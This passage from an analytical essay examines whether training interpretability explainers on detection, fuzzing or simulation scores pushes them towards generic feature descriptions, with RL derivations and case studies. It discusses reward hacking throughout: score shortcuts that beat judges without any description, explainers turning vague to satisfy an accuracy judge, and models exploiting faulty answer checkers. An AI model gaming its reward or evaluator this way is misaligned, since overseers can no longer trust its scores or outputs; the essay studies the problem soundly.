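This makes "plural nouns" an awkward example for McCann's argument. He asks readers to imagine that the label scores 0.95 for one feature (he didn't score any of the labels), and points out that it would also score high for the other 100 features with that label if they are active on overlapping texts. But a snippet of ordinary English often contains a plural noun.

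Suppose 80% of the negatives contain a plural noun and the judge recognises 98% of them. The label "plural nouns" would then have a balanced accuracy of about 0.60 on detection for the feature that is active only in algebra. "Plural nouns in algebra" would score much higher, even if the judge missed one in ten activating texts. "Plural nouns" could score 0.95 on detection only for a feature that is active on nearly all plural nouns.

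Fuzzing is more favourable to the label "plural nouns". EleutherAI built its 2024 fuzzing tests entirely from texts that activate the feature, and deliberately misplaced the marks in two out of every seven. For the algebra feature, every test text would be about algebra. Any plural noun in such a text activates the feature, so the misplaced marks would always be on other kinds of words. A judge using "plural nouns" could therefore get every item right. Adding "in algebra" could only lower the score, by leading the judge to reject a text that doesn't look enough like algebra.

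When EleutherAI inspected individual features in these early fuzzing tests, it also found that the judge was very bad at recognising the wrongly marked examples, perhaps because the task was too hard for the model. If a judge can't recognise these examples, the differences between descriptions' scores come mostly from the activating texts, where a generic description has the advantage.

Scores favour generic descriptions only up to a point. The safest description covers everything the feature responds to and rarely matches the negatives used in that test. In detection with random texts, "names of rivers" can meet both conditions, but "plural nouns" can't. In fuzzing within activating texts, either description can meet them.

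### How much the score depends on the wording

A description affects its score only through the judge's verdicts, so two descriptions that lead to the same verdicts on the test texts get the same score, however much they differ in meaning. This is why dropping "African" from a description can lower its score so little.

Large changes in wording can also leave scores nearly unchanged. Boggust and colleagues compared ordinary-language descriptions with a compact notation they had designed, using GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge. For one feature, an ordinary description explained at length that the number 54 indicates a year, a time or another numeric reference, while the notation gave only the string "54". Descriptions in the notation had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two ordinary-language methods, but scored about as well overall. The similar scores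 may be deserved in this case, since much of the extra text was padding. However, scores alone don't show whether omitted words were padding or an important restriction.

Chen's work on shortcuts shows that a high score is possible without any description. On Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, the middle-token rule from the opening section scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the judges, though the rule's score depends on where the reconstructed marks in the negatives fall.

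A second rule is less exposed to that uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks. Neuronpedia's code marks the tokens in an activating text that reach at least 30% of its maximum activation. In every negative, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens are active at all in the activating texts. The negatives therefore get more marks, an average of 3.6 against 1.9. The rule labels a text "active" whenever its number of marks differs from the fixed number in the negatives, and it scores 0.969.

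Chen found a similar giveaway in the current version of delphi. Its sampler marks the same position in every negative, and that position is marked in only 4.3% of the positives. A rule that answers "active" whenever the position is unmarked is therefore right on 95.7% of the positives and all of the negatives, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.98. More generally, Chen proves a limit for every rule that looks only at the marks:

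BA ≤ (1 + d) / 2

Here d is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on the positives and on the negatives. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if no mark appears in both groups. If d is 0, a rule of this kind can't score above 0.5, so any higher score would have to come from the text and the description.

Simulation has a comparable problem. OpenAI's published test sets list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Chen found that predicting activity on every token of those five texts, and nowhere else, gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts. But the result suggests that a description can get a good simulation score by helping the judge recognise the right kind of text, even if it doesn't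 identify which words matter.

None of this shows that the judges ignored the descriptions. Their answers rarely matched the middle-token rule on items where that rule was wrong, although Chen had only 16 such items for each judge. But the judges may have used the number of marks, because their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule also did well.

A more direct check is to give the judge the wrong description. Chen did this for simulation, using longer windows of text cut at random positions so that the active token could be anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of permitted answers instead of generating text, averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions of 49 features and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.194 and 0.019, so both models' scores clearly depend on the descriptions.

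A shuffled description usually belongs to an unrelated feature. A judge given "names of rivers" for a feature that responds to legal terms will get almost everything wrong. Passing the shuffling check therefore shows that a score can separate a relevant description from an irrelevant one, but not that it can separate "names of rivers" from "names of African rivers". The natural control for that is to swap in the description of a neighbouring feature.

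Chen also compared different descriptions of the same feature, which is closer to the choice an explainer faces. Neuronpedia had 105 descriptions of the 49 features, or about two each, and Jev scored them all. For 36 of the features, the description that scored best on Neuronpedia's own snippets also scored best on the randomly cut windows, compared with about half expected by chance. But when Chen split each test set in half, the best description differed between the halves 25% of the time for one set and 31% for the other. With ten windows per feature, the scores were too noisy to establish which description was better.

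## Does optimisation push the explainer towards generic descriptions?

McCann makes the drift claim in what he calls Observation 1, directly after his proposition about shared descriptions. The claim seems to need an argument with four steps:

1. A feature's score doesn't depend on whether the description also fits other features.
2. A generic description scores at least as well as a specific one.
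3. Selection favours descriptions with higher scores.
4. So the explainer drifts towards generic descriptions.

Step 1 describes the formula correctly, although a neighbour's texts can appear by chance among the negatives. McCann extends step 1 to fuzzing, simulation and intervention scoring. He concedes that intervention scoring comes closer to identifying a feature because it tests what the feature causes, but points out that several related features could have the same effect. Step 3 is close to a definition of selection pressure.

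The argument depends mostly on step 2, which McCann never states. He equates the highest-scoring description with the generic one. In the river example, this is true only when texts about other rivers are rare among the negatives.

The judge's instructions can also prevent the push towards generic descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to rate an existing explanation from 1 to 5 against examples of the feature's activity. Only a precise, nearly complete explanation can score 5, while one that is slightly too broad can score 4 and one that is moderately broad can score 3. The prompt also warns against vague words such as "things" and "terms". If the judge follows these instructions, "names of rivers" should lose points when every example is an African river.

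Even if step 2 is true as written, step 4 doesn't follow, because "at least as well" includes ties.

McCann predicts descriptions that are true of the feature's whole collision cluster, but he defines that cluster by the descriptions the features already have. If an explainer wrote "names of African rivers" for only one feature, that feature would be in a cluster of one, and even this specific description would be true of the whole cluster. The claim makes more sense if it is about the feature's neighbours, which don't depend on what the explainer writes. Drift then means that descriptions increasingly fit the neighbours as well as the target.

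### What happens when the scores tie

Suppose "names of rivers" and "names of African rivers" get the same score. A person picking the best of several candidates then has to break the tie some other way. Picking at random doesn't change the share of generic descriptions. Picking the shorter one would favour the generic description, but because of the tie-break rule rather than the score.

Reinforcement learning can turn a tie into a preference. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and has no penalty for changing its habits. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its advantage (its reward minus the learner's current average reward), then:

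d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one has the larger product of probability and advantage, so its lead grows. The learner tries it more often and so reinforces it more often.

For example, suppose an explainer writes the generic description 20% of the time, the specific one 10% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. The generic and specific descriptions both score 1, and the wrong one scores 0. Solving the equation shows that when wrong descriptions have fallen to 5%, the generic description has risen to 83% and the specific one to only 12%. Although the two always score the same, the ratio of generic to specific has grown from 2:1 to almost 7:1.

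But if the specific description had started at 20% and the generic one at 10%, the specific one would have won by the same margin. A tie amplifies any existing lead, so it produces drift towards generic descriptions only if they start ahead.

It is quite plausible that optimisation pushes the explainer towards generic descriptions when these are short, common phrases. There is one obvious way to write "names of rivers" but many ways to write a specific version ("rivers in Africa", "African river names"). If each wording counts as a separate outcome, a generic wording that starts with a probability of 10% can outgrow ten specific wordings that start at 4% each, even though the specific ones are four times as likely in total at the start. The effect would probably be weaker in a real language model, because reinforcing one wording also makes similar wordings more likely.

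Many training set-ups penalise the explainer for moving away from the starting model. When two descriptions get exactly the same score, this penalty, however small, keeps the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum the same as in the starting model. Sinha and colleagues say only that the penalty opposes the collapse, which understates its effect in this case.

### How far a small advantage can go

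Let π₀(y) be the probability that the explainer writes description y before training, π(y) the probability afterwards, and R(y) the expected score of y. Training with a penalty looks for the π that maximises:

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the explainer's output distribution hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the starting distribution. β sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

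To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each π(y), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that the maximum is unique. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution.

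With one generic and one specific description, all that matters is the score gap Δ, which is the generic description's score minus the specific one's:

odds of generic after training = odds before × exp(Δ/β)

When 1% of the negatives mention other rivers, the river example has a gap of 0.0355. If the explainer initially writes the generic description 20% of the time, the odds of that description are one to four. Optimisation multiplies these odds by about 1.4 at β = 0.1 and by about 35 at β = 0.01. The table also includes a tie and the case where half the negatives mention other rivers, which has a gap of −0.185.

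| Score gap (generic minus specific) | Generic share at the start | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.0355 | 20% | 26% | 90% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −0.185 | 20% | 4% | almost 0% |

If the penalty is weak, a score gap of less than 0.04 in favour of generic descriptions can make an explainer's output almost entirely generic. Someone watching the scores might not notice, because the average rises by only about 0.025 while the generic share goes from 20% to 90%. The same pressure pushes the explainer just as effectively towards specific descriptions when those score higher. With the more capable judge from the previous section, both the gap and the drift nearly disappear.

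These figures describe the optimum for a single feature, and training may stop well short of it. An explainer also has to describe thousands of features with one set of weights. If it can distinguish the features that have common neighbours, it can be specific for those and generic for the rest. Otherwise, it may learn one general rule, such as leaving out the region, based on the average gap across features.

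Suppose every feature has a gap of either +0.0355 or −0.185. Leaving out the region raises the average score only if fewer than about 16% of features have the negative gap. Because a description that is too broad loses more on each of those features than it gains on each of the others, a minority of features with common neighbours could be enough to stop the drift towards generic descriptions.

### Noisy scores and precise ones

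The formula uses expected scores, but anyone choosing between two descriptions sees only measured ones. Suppose each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 0.071, twice the 0.0355 gap in expected scores, and the generic description scores higher about 69% of the time.

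Halving the errors, which would usually take about four times as many test texts, raises the generic description's win rate to 84%. With no error, it would always win. Using more test texts, the natural response to an unreliable score, therefore makes selection favour the bias more strongly when the score is biased.

If an explainer writes generic descriptions 20% of the time, keeping the higher-scoring of two candidates raises the generic share to 26% with the larger scoring errors, 31% with the smaller ones and 36% with none. Keeping the best of ten with no scoring errors would raise it to 89%, because a specific description could win only if all ten candidates were specific.

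An error of 0.05 is realistic for small tests. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection on ten activating texts and ten random ones per feature, with a yes-or-no verdict for each text. Changing one verdict moves the score by 0.05, which is more than the gap in the river example.

They also had a language model write three paraphrases of each description and scored all four versions on the same texts. Most of the variation in detection scores came from consistent differences between features (82% on the smaller model and 93% on the larger). Given the overall spread of the scores, this means rewording alone typically moved a detection score by about 0.045. It typically moved a fuzzing score by 0.08 to 0.09. The true effect of wording may be somewhat larger, because the same model wrote the paraphrases and judged them.

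An explainer can also raise its score by rewording a description without changing its meaning. If wording shifts scores by a standard deviation of 0.045, the best of four equivalent wordings would score about 0.046 above average, which is more than the gain from shortening "names of African rivers" to "names of rivers". Much of the optimisation might therefore go into finding phrases that the judge scores highly, without making the descriptions any broader. This comparison is rough because average detection scores in these experiments were mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, and wording probably matters less for descriptions that already score 0.95.

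Simulation scores were much less steady. Van der Ben and colleagues drew five different sets of activating examples for Pythia feature 2208 and had the explainer write a new description from each set. Three of the descriptions were identical ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), but their simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The other two descriptions were almost the same and scored 0.498 and −0.177. The detection score was 0.650 all five times.

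Averaging over features didn't remove the problem. Average detection scores barely moved between the five draws, but on the smaller model the average simulation score ranged from −0.124 to 0.522. This may be partly because the prompt printed in the paper calls for only one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as predicting activity token by token. One number per text would leave few numbers for each correlation. Under these conditions, choosing between descriptions by a single simulation score would be close to picking at random.

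### Why noise doesn't protect a long training run

Noise in the score makes a single choice less reliable, but reinforcement learning repeats the choice many thousands of times, so errors that average to zero largely cancel out. In the exponential formula, these errors don't change the optimum because only the expected score matters. Longer training does not remove a bias in the score.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, deliberately adding random or systematic errors to the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, but systematic errors that rewarded wrong answers did lasting damage because the models could learn to produce those answers.

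In one of these systematic errors, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, much as random negatives let "names of rivers" pass for a feature about African rivers. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Because almost every answer then earned full reward, training did little to make the models more exact, and their accuracy levelled off below the level reached with an error-free checker. It didn't collapse, since models can produce roughly right answers without losing the ability to do arithmetic.

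In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They report that the damage in these arithmetic experiments depended on how much reward the error gave and how often the model already triggered it. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the model did not exploit a false reward that came only half the time, because it gained too little from it.

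Generic descriptions easily meet the frequency condition, since explainers write them without being trained to. It is less clear whether they raise the reward enough. In the arithmetic experiments, a wrong answer could receive the full reward of 1, while dropping "African" gains only a few hundredths of a point.

Some training algorithms enlarge small gaps. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi describe as part of the recipe behind most open reasoning models, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and converts each reward r into:

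A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

Suppose a large group is 20% generic and the scores contain no error. Each generic description then gets an advantage of +2 and each specific one −0.5, whether the gap is 0.0355 or 0.9, because the division cancels the gap. With a gap of 0.0355 and measurement errors of 0.05, the average generic advantage is about 0.55. Halving the errors raises it to 0.99. Here, too, a more precise score pushes the explainer harder towards generic descriptions, and a small gap may not do much to prevent this.

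### Do collisions follow from having too few labels?

McCann also makes an argument that doesn't depend on which description scores higher. If N features share k different labels, descriptive resolution can't exceed log₂ k bits, so at least log₂(N/k) bits are missing. If a million features shared a thousand labels, about 10 bits would be missing on average, equivalent to having to pick the right feature from a thousand candidates for each label. He therefore calls the 82.1% collision rate in the human labels "the equilibrium behaviour" of any labelling process with far fewer outputs than inputs.

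The bound is correct, but the annotators could write any label they liked. They happened to use 235 distinct labels for the 722 features, and could have written a different one for each.

Larger collections wouldn't run out of labels either, because even three words allow far more combinations than there are features, and a labeller can always add a detail.

"Equilibrium" also suggests a process that has settled under some pressure. The human labels are a single set that nobody optimised against a score, so they can't show where such a process would settle.

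McCann also argues that optimising detection scores within a narrow range of broad noun phrases will produce more broad noun phrases. This is true if the explainer can write nothing else, but if it can also write longer descriptions and they score better, optimisation will push it towards those. The outcome again depends on the gap in score between the two kinds of description.

Explainers are often allowed to write longer descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues normally asked for one or two sentences. When they limited descriptions to ten words, simulation scores fell for both explainers on the larger model and hardly changed on the smaller one. Selecting by simulation score on the larger model could therefore have favoured the longer descriptions. They report the effect on detection inconsistently, describing a fall on the larger model in the text but a minimal effect in a figure caption.

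Longer descriptions aren't always more specific, because adding alternatives to a list makes a description broader as well as longer. One explainer described a feature of the larger model as "Specific names, places, or technical terms", which would fit very many features.

### Would machine labels collide more than human ones?

Early in his paper, McCann writes that the problem must be worse for machine labels "by construction", though he later says only that it is likely to be. His reasons are that automatic explainers see fewer examples than the human experts did, work to a tighter budget, and are selected by a score that isn't sensitive to collisions.

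Seeing fewer examples can also make descriptions narrower. In a review of earlier work, van der Ben and colleagues report that explainers shown only the most strongly activating texts write concise, specific descriptions that miss the rest of what the feature responds to. Explainers shown texts from the whole range of activation strengths can write descriptions that are too broad. Showing more examples raises scores slightly, and they suggest this may be because the descriptions become more general without becoming more accurate. If so, this would be some evidence for step 2, but they didn't test it separately.

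McCann's last reason is that selection uses a score insensitive to collisions. This assumes the point in dispute, because a score that doesn't penalise collisions doesn't necessarily favour them.

An explainer can give different features nearly the same description. Van der Ben and colleagues print descriptions of two features, numbered 63699 and 4081, from the same SAE on the larger model. With examples from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, the first was "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" and the second began "Titles, headings, or introductory sentences". The two had the same detection score (0.600) and nearly the same simulation score (0.677 and 0.675). With examples from computer code, the explainer described both features as assembly language with comments. But with examples from Wikipedia, it described one as attributions of statements and the other as passive constructions.

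Counting exact matches would have missed all of this. But nobody had selected these descriptions for their scores, so they are not evidence of drift. Two features chosen to illustrate a different point also can't be used to estimate a collision rate.

A fair comparison would use an automatic explainer to describe the same 722 features, then count collisions by meaning in both sets of labels. Until someone does that, McCann's claim that machine labels collide more is a guess, though a reasonable one for short labels.

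### What would refute the drift claim

Even a very high collision rate among machine labels wouldn't establish drift, because drift is a change caused by optimisation. Testing for drift requires comparing the same explainer's descriptions of the same features before and after it is trained on a detection score with random negatives.

Measuring the false positive rate on neighbours' texts would test whether optimisation makes descriptions generic. This rate is how often a judge, going by the description, answers "active" on texts that activate a neighbour but not the target. The judge should be different from the one that supplied the reward, so that the result doesn't reflect one judge's quirks. If optimisation does make descriptions generic, the rate should rise along with the detection score. The general claim would be wrong if the rate stayed the same or fell in several explainers while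 their detection scores rose.

The experiment also needs a control, because training might shorten descriptions for reasons unrelated to the score. A second copy of the explainer could train for the same number of steps with the scores shuffled among the descriptions. Only the difference between the two copies' descriptions would count as drift caused by the score.

A more detailed test could check the narrower claim that explainers drift towards generic descriptions only where these score higher. Before training, researchers could score a generic and a specific description of each feature on many texts. Where the generic description scores higher, training should make the explainer's descriptions more generic, and more so as the penalty β gets smaller. Where the specific one scores higher, they should become more specific. If descriptions in both groups became equally generic, the difference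 in scores couldn't be the cause, and a tendency to write short phrases would be a more likely explanation.

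## Has the drift been observed in a trained explainer?

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of an explainer trained on a detection score. The closest evidence is a side experiment that Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in an appendix to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They rewarded an explainer for making accurate claims, and over a long training run its descriptions became vague.

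### A reward for accurate claims

The explainer in this experiment describes single activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rather than SAE features. It is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). A second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the explainer's text, and the explainer gets a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. Explainers trained this way often make false claims about the text Qwen3-8B was reading, so Bazzani and Mossing added a second reward, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

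For each activation, the explainer writes eight descriptions. The judge sees all eight in shuffled order, together with the text up to that point and four sampled continuations of at most 40 tokens each. It checks claims about the text against the text, and claims about what comes next against the continuations. Each description gets a score s from 1 to 9, and the reward becomes:

reward = −(reconstruction error) + β(s − 5)/4

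Here β is the weight on the judge's score, set to 0.0213, and is unrelated to the β of the previous section. A score of 5 adds nothing to the reward, a 9 adds 0.0213 and a 1 subtracts 0.0213. These amounts are small, but so are differences in reconstruction error, and at this weight the judge's score accounts for about half of the variation in the reward.

Bazzani and Mossing recommend training the explainer on reconstruction alone for 500 iterations and then for 50 more with the judge. The judge's weight rises steadily over the first 25 of those 50 and then stays constant. When they did this with three copies of the explainer, the share of accurate claims rose substantially.

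Bazzani and Mossing chose such a short phase because of an earlier attempt that applied the judge's reward throughout training. That attempt also cut false claims, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged, not more informative. Opus 4.8 also rated vagueness, and its rating rose from 3.2 to 3.6 during the short phase, which they treat as a small rise compared with the long run.

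### A Korean-language event, described twice

They print two examples from the long run, each next to a description by an explainer trained only on reconstruction. In one, Qwen's input was an announcement about an event run by a Korean language programme. The winner of something would receive Cornell gift cards, students who had completed three years of Korean courses would get a mention, and the text broke off just before stating what the programme wanted to raise awareness of.

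The explainer trained without the judge described a presentation by a student organisation at UC Berkeley that promoted a Korean club at Loyola Chicago and encouraged Korean students from China to take classes. Neither university appears in the passage. The explainer trained with the judge described an academic event or presentation involving Korean language or cultural participation, probably at a university, and included the phrase "broader significance or institutional recognition".

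The second description is no shorter than the first. Much of its hedging comes from offering alternatives. It uses "or" ten times, compared with once in the first. Each "or" makes a claim easier to satisfy, so the description fits more texts.

In this example, though, the vaguer description mostly dropped invented details and lost little that was true. Both descriptions identify the Korean theme, the university setting and the phrase about raising awareness, and neither mentions the gift cards. McCann predicts that an explainer will instead give up true details, as when it shortens "names of African rivers" to "names of rivers". An explainer that can't recover the name of the university from the activation should say "a university", because that is the most informative true statement it can make.

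Counting the correct specific claims in each description would distinguish the two cases. Bazzani and Mossing already had Opus split descriptions into claims and grade each one, but their accuracy measure is the share of checkable claims that are correct. That share rises when the explainer drops a false claim, even if it adds no true ones.

### Why the instructions might not have prevented it

The published rubric for the short phase gives high credit to specific, correct claims and "near-nothing" to vague statements that are true but uninformative. If the long run used the same rubric, the explainer became vague even though the judge had explicit instructions not to reward vagueness.

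The paper doesn't state which rubric or weight the long run used. It describes the long run as "penalizing false claims" and the later short phase as also rewarding true ones. This may be loose wording, but if the long run's reward only punished errors, an explainer could do well by avoiding anything the judge could check, and the result would tell us little about better-designed rewards.

Drift could still happen under the published rubric, because it also tells the judge that incorrect claims "cost heavily". As a simplified example with invented numbers, let a specific claim earn 1 point if it is right and lose 2 if it is wrong, while a vague claim earns 0.05. If specific claims are right with probability p, the specific claim has the higher expected value only when:

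p − 2(1 − p) > 0.05

This requires p to be above about 68%. With a penalty of only 1 point, p would still have to be above 52.5%.

NLA explainers can fall far short of that. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an NLA for a larger Qwen model. Only 12.4% of the names, numbers and similar details in its descriptions appeared in the source text. With that success rate and a 2-point penalty, a specific claim would lose 1.63 points on average. The explainer could learn to get more details right, as the reward is meant to encourage, but it can raise its score sooner by leaving details out.

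The training algorithm could strengthen this effect. Bazzani and Mossing used GRPO, so a description only has to do better than the others in its group of eight. If seven descriptions with errors score 2 and a vague one scores 4, the vague one gets an advantage of about +2.6 from the judge's part of the reward, even though 4 is below the neutral score of 5.

Claims about what comes next are especially risky because they count for half of the judge's score, and a precise forecast can easily contradict four short continuations that differ. A vaguer forecast, such as "an organisational or cultural claim", is much safer.

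The reconstruction reward should discourage vagueness, since vague text gives the second model less information. But when the judge's score accounts for half of the variation in reward, an explanation with somewhat worse reconstruction can still earn a higher total reward if the judge scores it sufficiently higher.

A long run with a factual reward may not always end this way. In the LessWrong experiment, the author added a reward equal to the share of named details in a description that a program could find in the source text. After 800 steps, this share had risen from 12.4% to 41.7%, while reconstruction stayed about the same (variance explained went from 0.413 to 0.419). Ten language models acting as judges preferred the new descriptions 83.6% of the time.

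The steady reconstruction suggests that the explainer hadn't simply stopped giving details, because swapping the names and numbers for others had hurt reconstruction badly. But the post doesn't report how many details each description contained or how vague the descriptions were. The explainer could have raised its share of correct details partly by dropping doubtful names. For example, a description with one correct name and one wrong one scores 0.5, and removing the wrong name raises the score to 1.

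### How far this applies to feature descriptions

The accuracy judge in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment checks a description's claims only against the text in question. A vague description can pass that check and still be useless for predicting when a feature is active, which is what detection tests. Detection would penalise "academic event or presentation" if random texts often fitted it.

Checking against the text can also penalise correct descriptions of the activation. To test how well the explainer reads activations, Bazzani and Mossing added concepts to Qwen's activations and checked whether the descriptions mentioned them. After the short phase, the descriptions mentioned the added concepts less often. One would expect this if the judge had been marking down anything missing from the text, although they don't test that explanation. None of their other evaluations got meaningfully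 worse, so the short phase probably didn't remove much useful information.

The vagueness ratings are also limited evidence. Opus both rated vagueness and supplied the reward, and the paper doesn't print the instructions it received for the ratings. Opus could evidently recognise vagueness when asked about it directly, which makes it more surprising that its reward didn't prevent vague descriptions. But nobody tested how many other activations the descriptions fitted, which would show whether they had become generic or were just hesitant in tone. Bazzani and Mossing present the long run, with two sample descriptions, as the reason for a design choice, not as a test of drift.

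### Explainers selected by simulation score

The nearest match to McCann's conditions is an older study, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained explainers on the neuron descriptions with the highest simulation scores. The neurons came from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, separately for the texts with the highest and the lowest activations. After a simulating judge scored the candidates, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best one for each neuron and set of texts. They then used this new explainer to write 25 candidates for every neuron in the model being explained and again kept the best. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on some of the descriptions they had kept.

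This is considerable selection pressure, and it raised the scores. An explainer without the fine-tuning would have needed about 150 candidates to match the fine-tuned explainer's best of 50.

Choi and colleagues also added five random texts to the 20 most strongly activating ones in each test set, "to penalize broad descriptions". Five is a weak safeguard against a description that is only slightly too broad, since even 20 random texts were too few in the river example.

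The safeguard works better against descriptions that say almost nothing. For one neuron, Choi and colleagues list five of the candidate descriptions. The winner, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments containing "ab" and similar strings, such as "stab" and "LAB". "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. Selection clearly favoured the specific description, but the alternative was vague and also described the neuron poorly, so the example doesn't show what happens when a generic description is true.

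The paper reports no measure of breadth or collision before and after selection. Early trials of a tool built on the descriptions suggested that users needed more precise descriptions and a score that measures precision, because someone who changes a neuron's activity also needs to know the related contexts in which it is inactive. This shows that precision was still a problem after selection, but it doesn't show whether selection had made it better or worse.

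Choi and colleagues also raise the possibility that their fine-tuned judge could learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to people. The explainer might then score well with descriptions that are harder to understand but no more generic. They trained the judge partly on descriptions that an earlier version of it had selected, so this training could have reinforced any such links.

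Their data would make a before-and-after comparison fairly easy. For each neuron, one could measure the false positive rate on neighbours' texts for a randomly chosen candidate and for the highest-scoring one.

Other trained explainers are less similar to McCann's case. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, taught models to reproduce Neuronpedia's existing descriptions of SAE features and evaluated the result with simulation scores. Such an explainer would tend to copy the breadth of those descriptions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training a model's explanations according to how well they let a judge predict its behaviour. This resembles a detection reward, but the explanations are about matters such as when the model refuses a request, not features.

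Several systems use feedback from measured activations instead. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts with broad descriptions and revises them "to maximize precision". *SAGE* narrowed a description from all contractions with "n't" to only "can't" after "won't" and "don't" failed to activate the feature. According to *SAEExplainer*, earlier methods used evaluation results only for scoring or filtering, not for teaching the explainer. Choi and colleagues are at least a partial exception, but the statement fits the general lack of experiments on drift.

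### Human descriptions score lower than automated ones

Comparisons with human experts give indirect evidence about what the scores reward. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions of neurons than people did. Later comparisons found the opposite.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of descriptions for 27 features from one SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability researchers wrote the first set, after trying their own prompts and turning features up or down to see the effect. The second set came from delphi, and the third from Parkhamchuk and Payne's AI agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both automated sets and judged all three.

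| Source of the descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The human description had the best average score for only one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne still consider the human descriptions better by their own criteria, which included covering edge cases, setting clear limits and stating effects on the model's output. They argue that the judge has trouble applying descriptions with many qualifications. They also see weak evidence that scores have a ceiling because some features have no clean one-sentence description.

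If qualifications do confuse the judge, that supports McCann's assumption that extra detail can lower a score even when it is correct, which the argument needs. But the examples don't consistently favour generic descriptions. For one feature, delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human description also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Delphi's description is narrower, and adding the other phrases could have raised its score by at most 2.5 points. The judge apparently did better with a simple rule that covered nearly every test text.

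Broad explanations did not reliably score high either. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection for one feature, while the similarly broad "function words in narrative text" scored 39% for another.

Some human explanations score low for reasons other than breadth. An expert found that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This explanation described the feature's role in the model but scored only 55%, while delphi's description of the input texts scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the output. Detection does little to reward explanations that report such effects, and the agent in their study rarely used the tool that could reveal them.

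The comparison is small, and the human descriptions differed from the automated ones in purpose, content and wording. Descriptions in Haiku's own phrasing may also be easier for it to apply. A cleaner test would have the judge score the same description with and without its qualifications.

Choi and colleagues' comparison removes one of these differences, because their human annotator was also trying to get a high score. The annotator was one of the researchers, had the best scores of four experts, and could revise descriptions after seeing the judge's results. On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. With a judge that hadn't been fine-tuned, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automated system chose from 25 candidates per neuron, while the human wrote about three, so some of the remaining gap may come from the number of attempts.

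## What do explainers trained on other scores do instead?

One explainer trained on a different score learned to write narrower descriptions of SAE features. Another learned to write detailed descriptions of activations, but often gets the details wrong. Neither score checks whether a description also fits other features or activations. McCann blames generic descriptions on this omission, but these two cases suggest that it isn't enough to produce them on its own.

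### A reward for texts that activate the feature

The explainer in *SAEExplainer* is a chat version of the model whose features it describes. The researchers add a feature's direction to the explainer's activations at a placeholder in the prompt, and don't give it any of the texts that activate the feature. They first train it to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions of 10,000 to 40,000 features, which teaches it the format and a rough link between directions and meanings.

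For each of several thousand new features, the explainer then writes six candidate descriptions. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run these texts through the model that has the feature. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any token in its four texts. This resembles generation scoring, except that the score doesn't depend on how many of the texts activate the feature.

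The researchers turn these scores into training pairs. The winner is the highest-scoring candidate, and the loser is normally the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, so the loser is often a plausible near miss. They drop a feature if no candidate activates it strongly enough, or if its best and worst candidates score within 10% of each other.

The explainer learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

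loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

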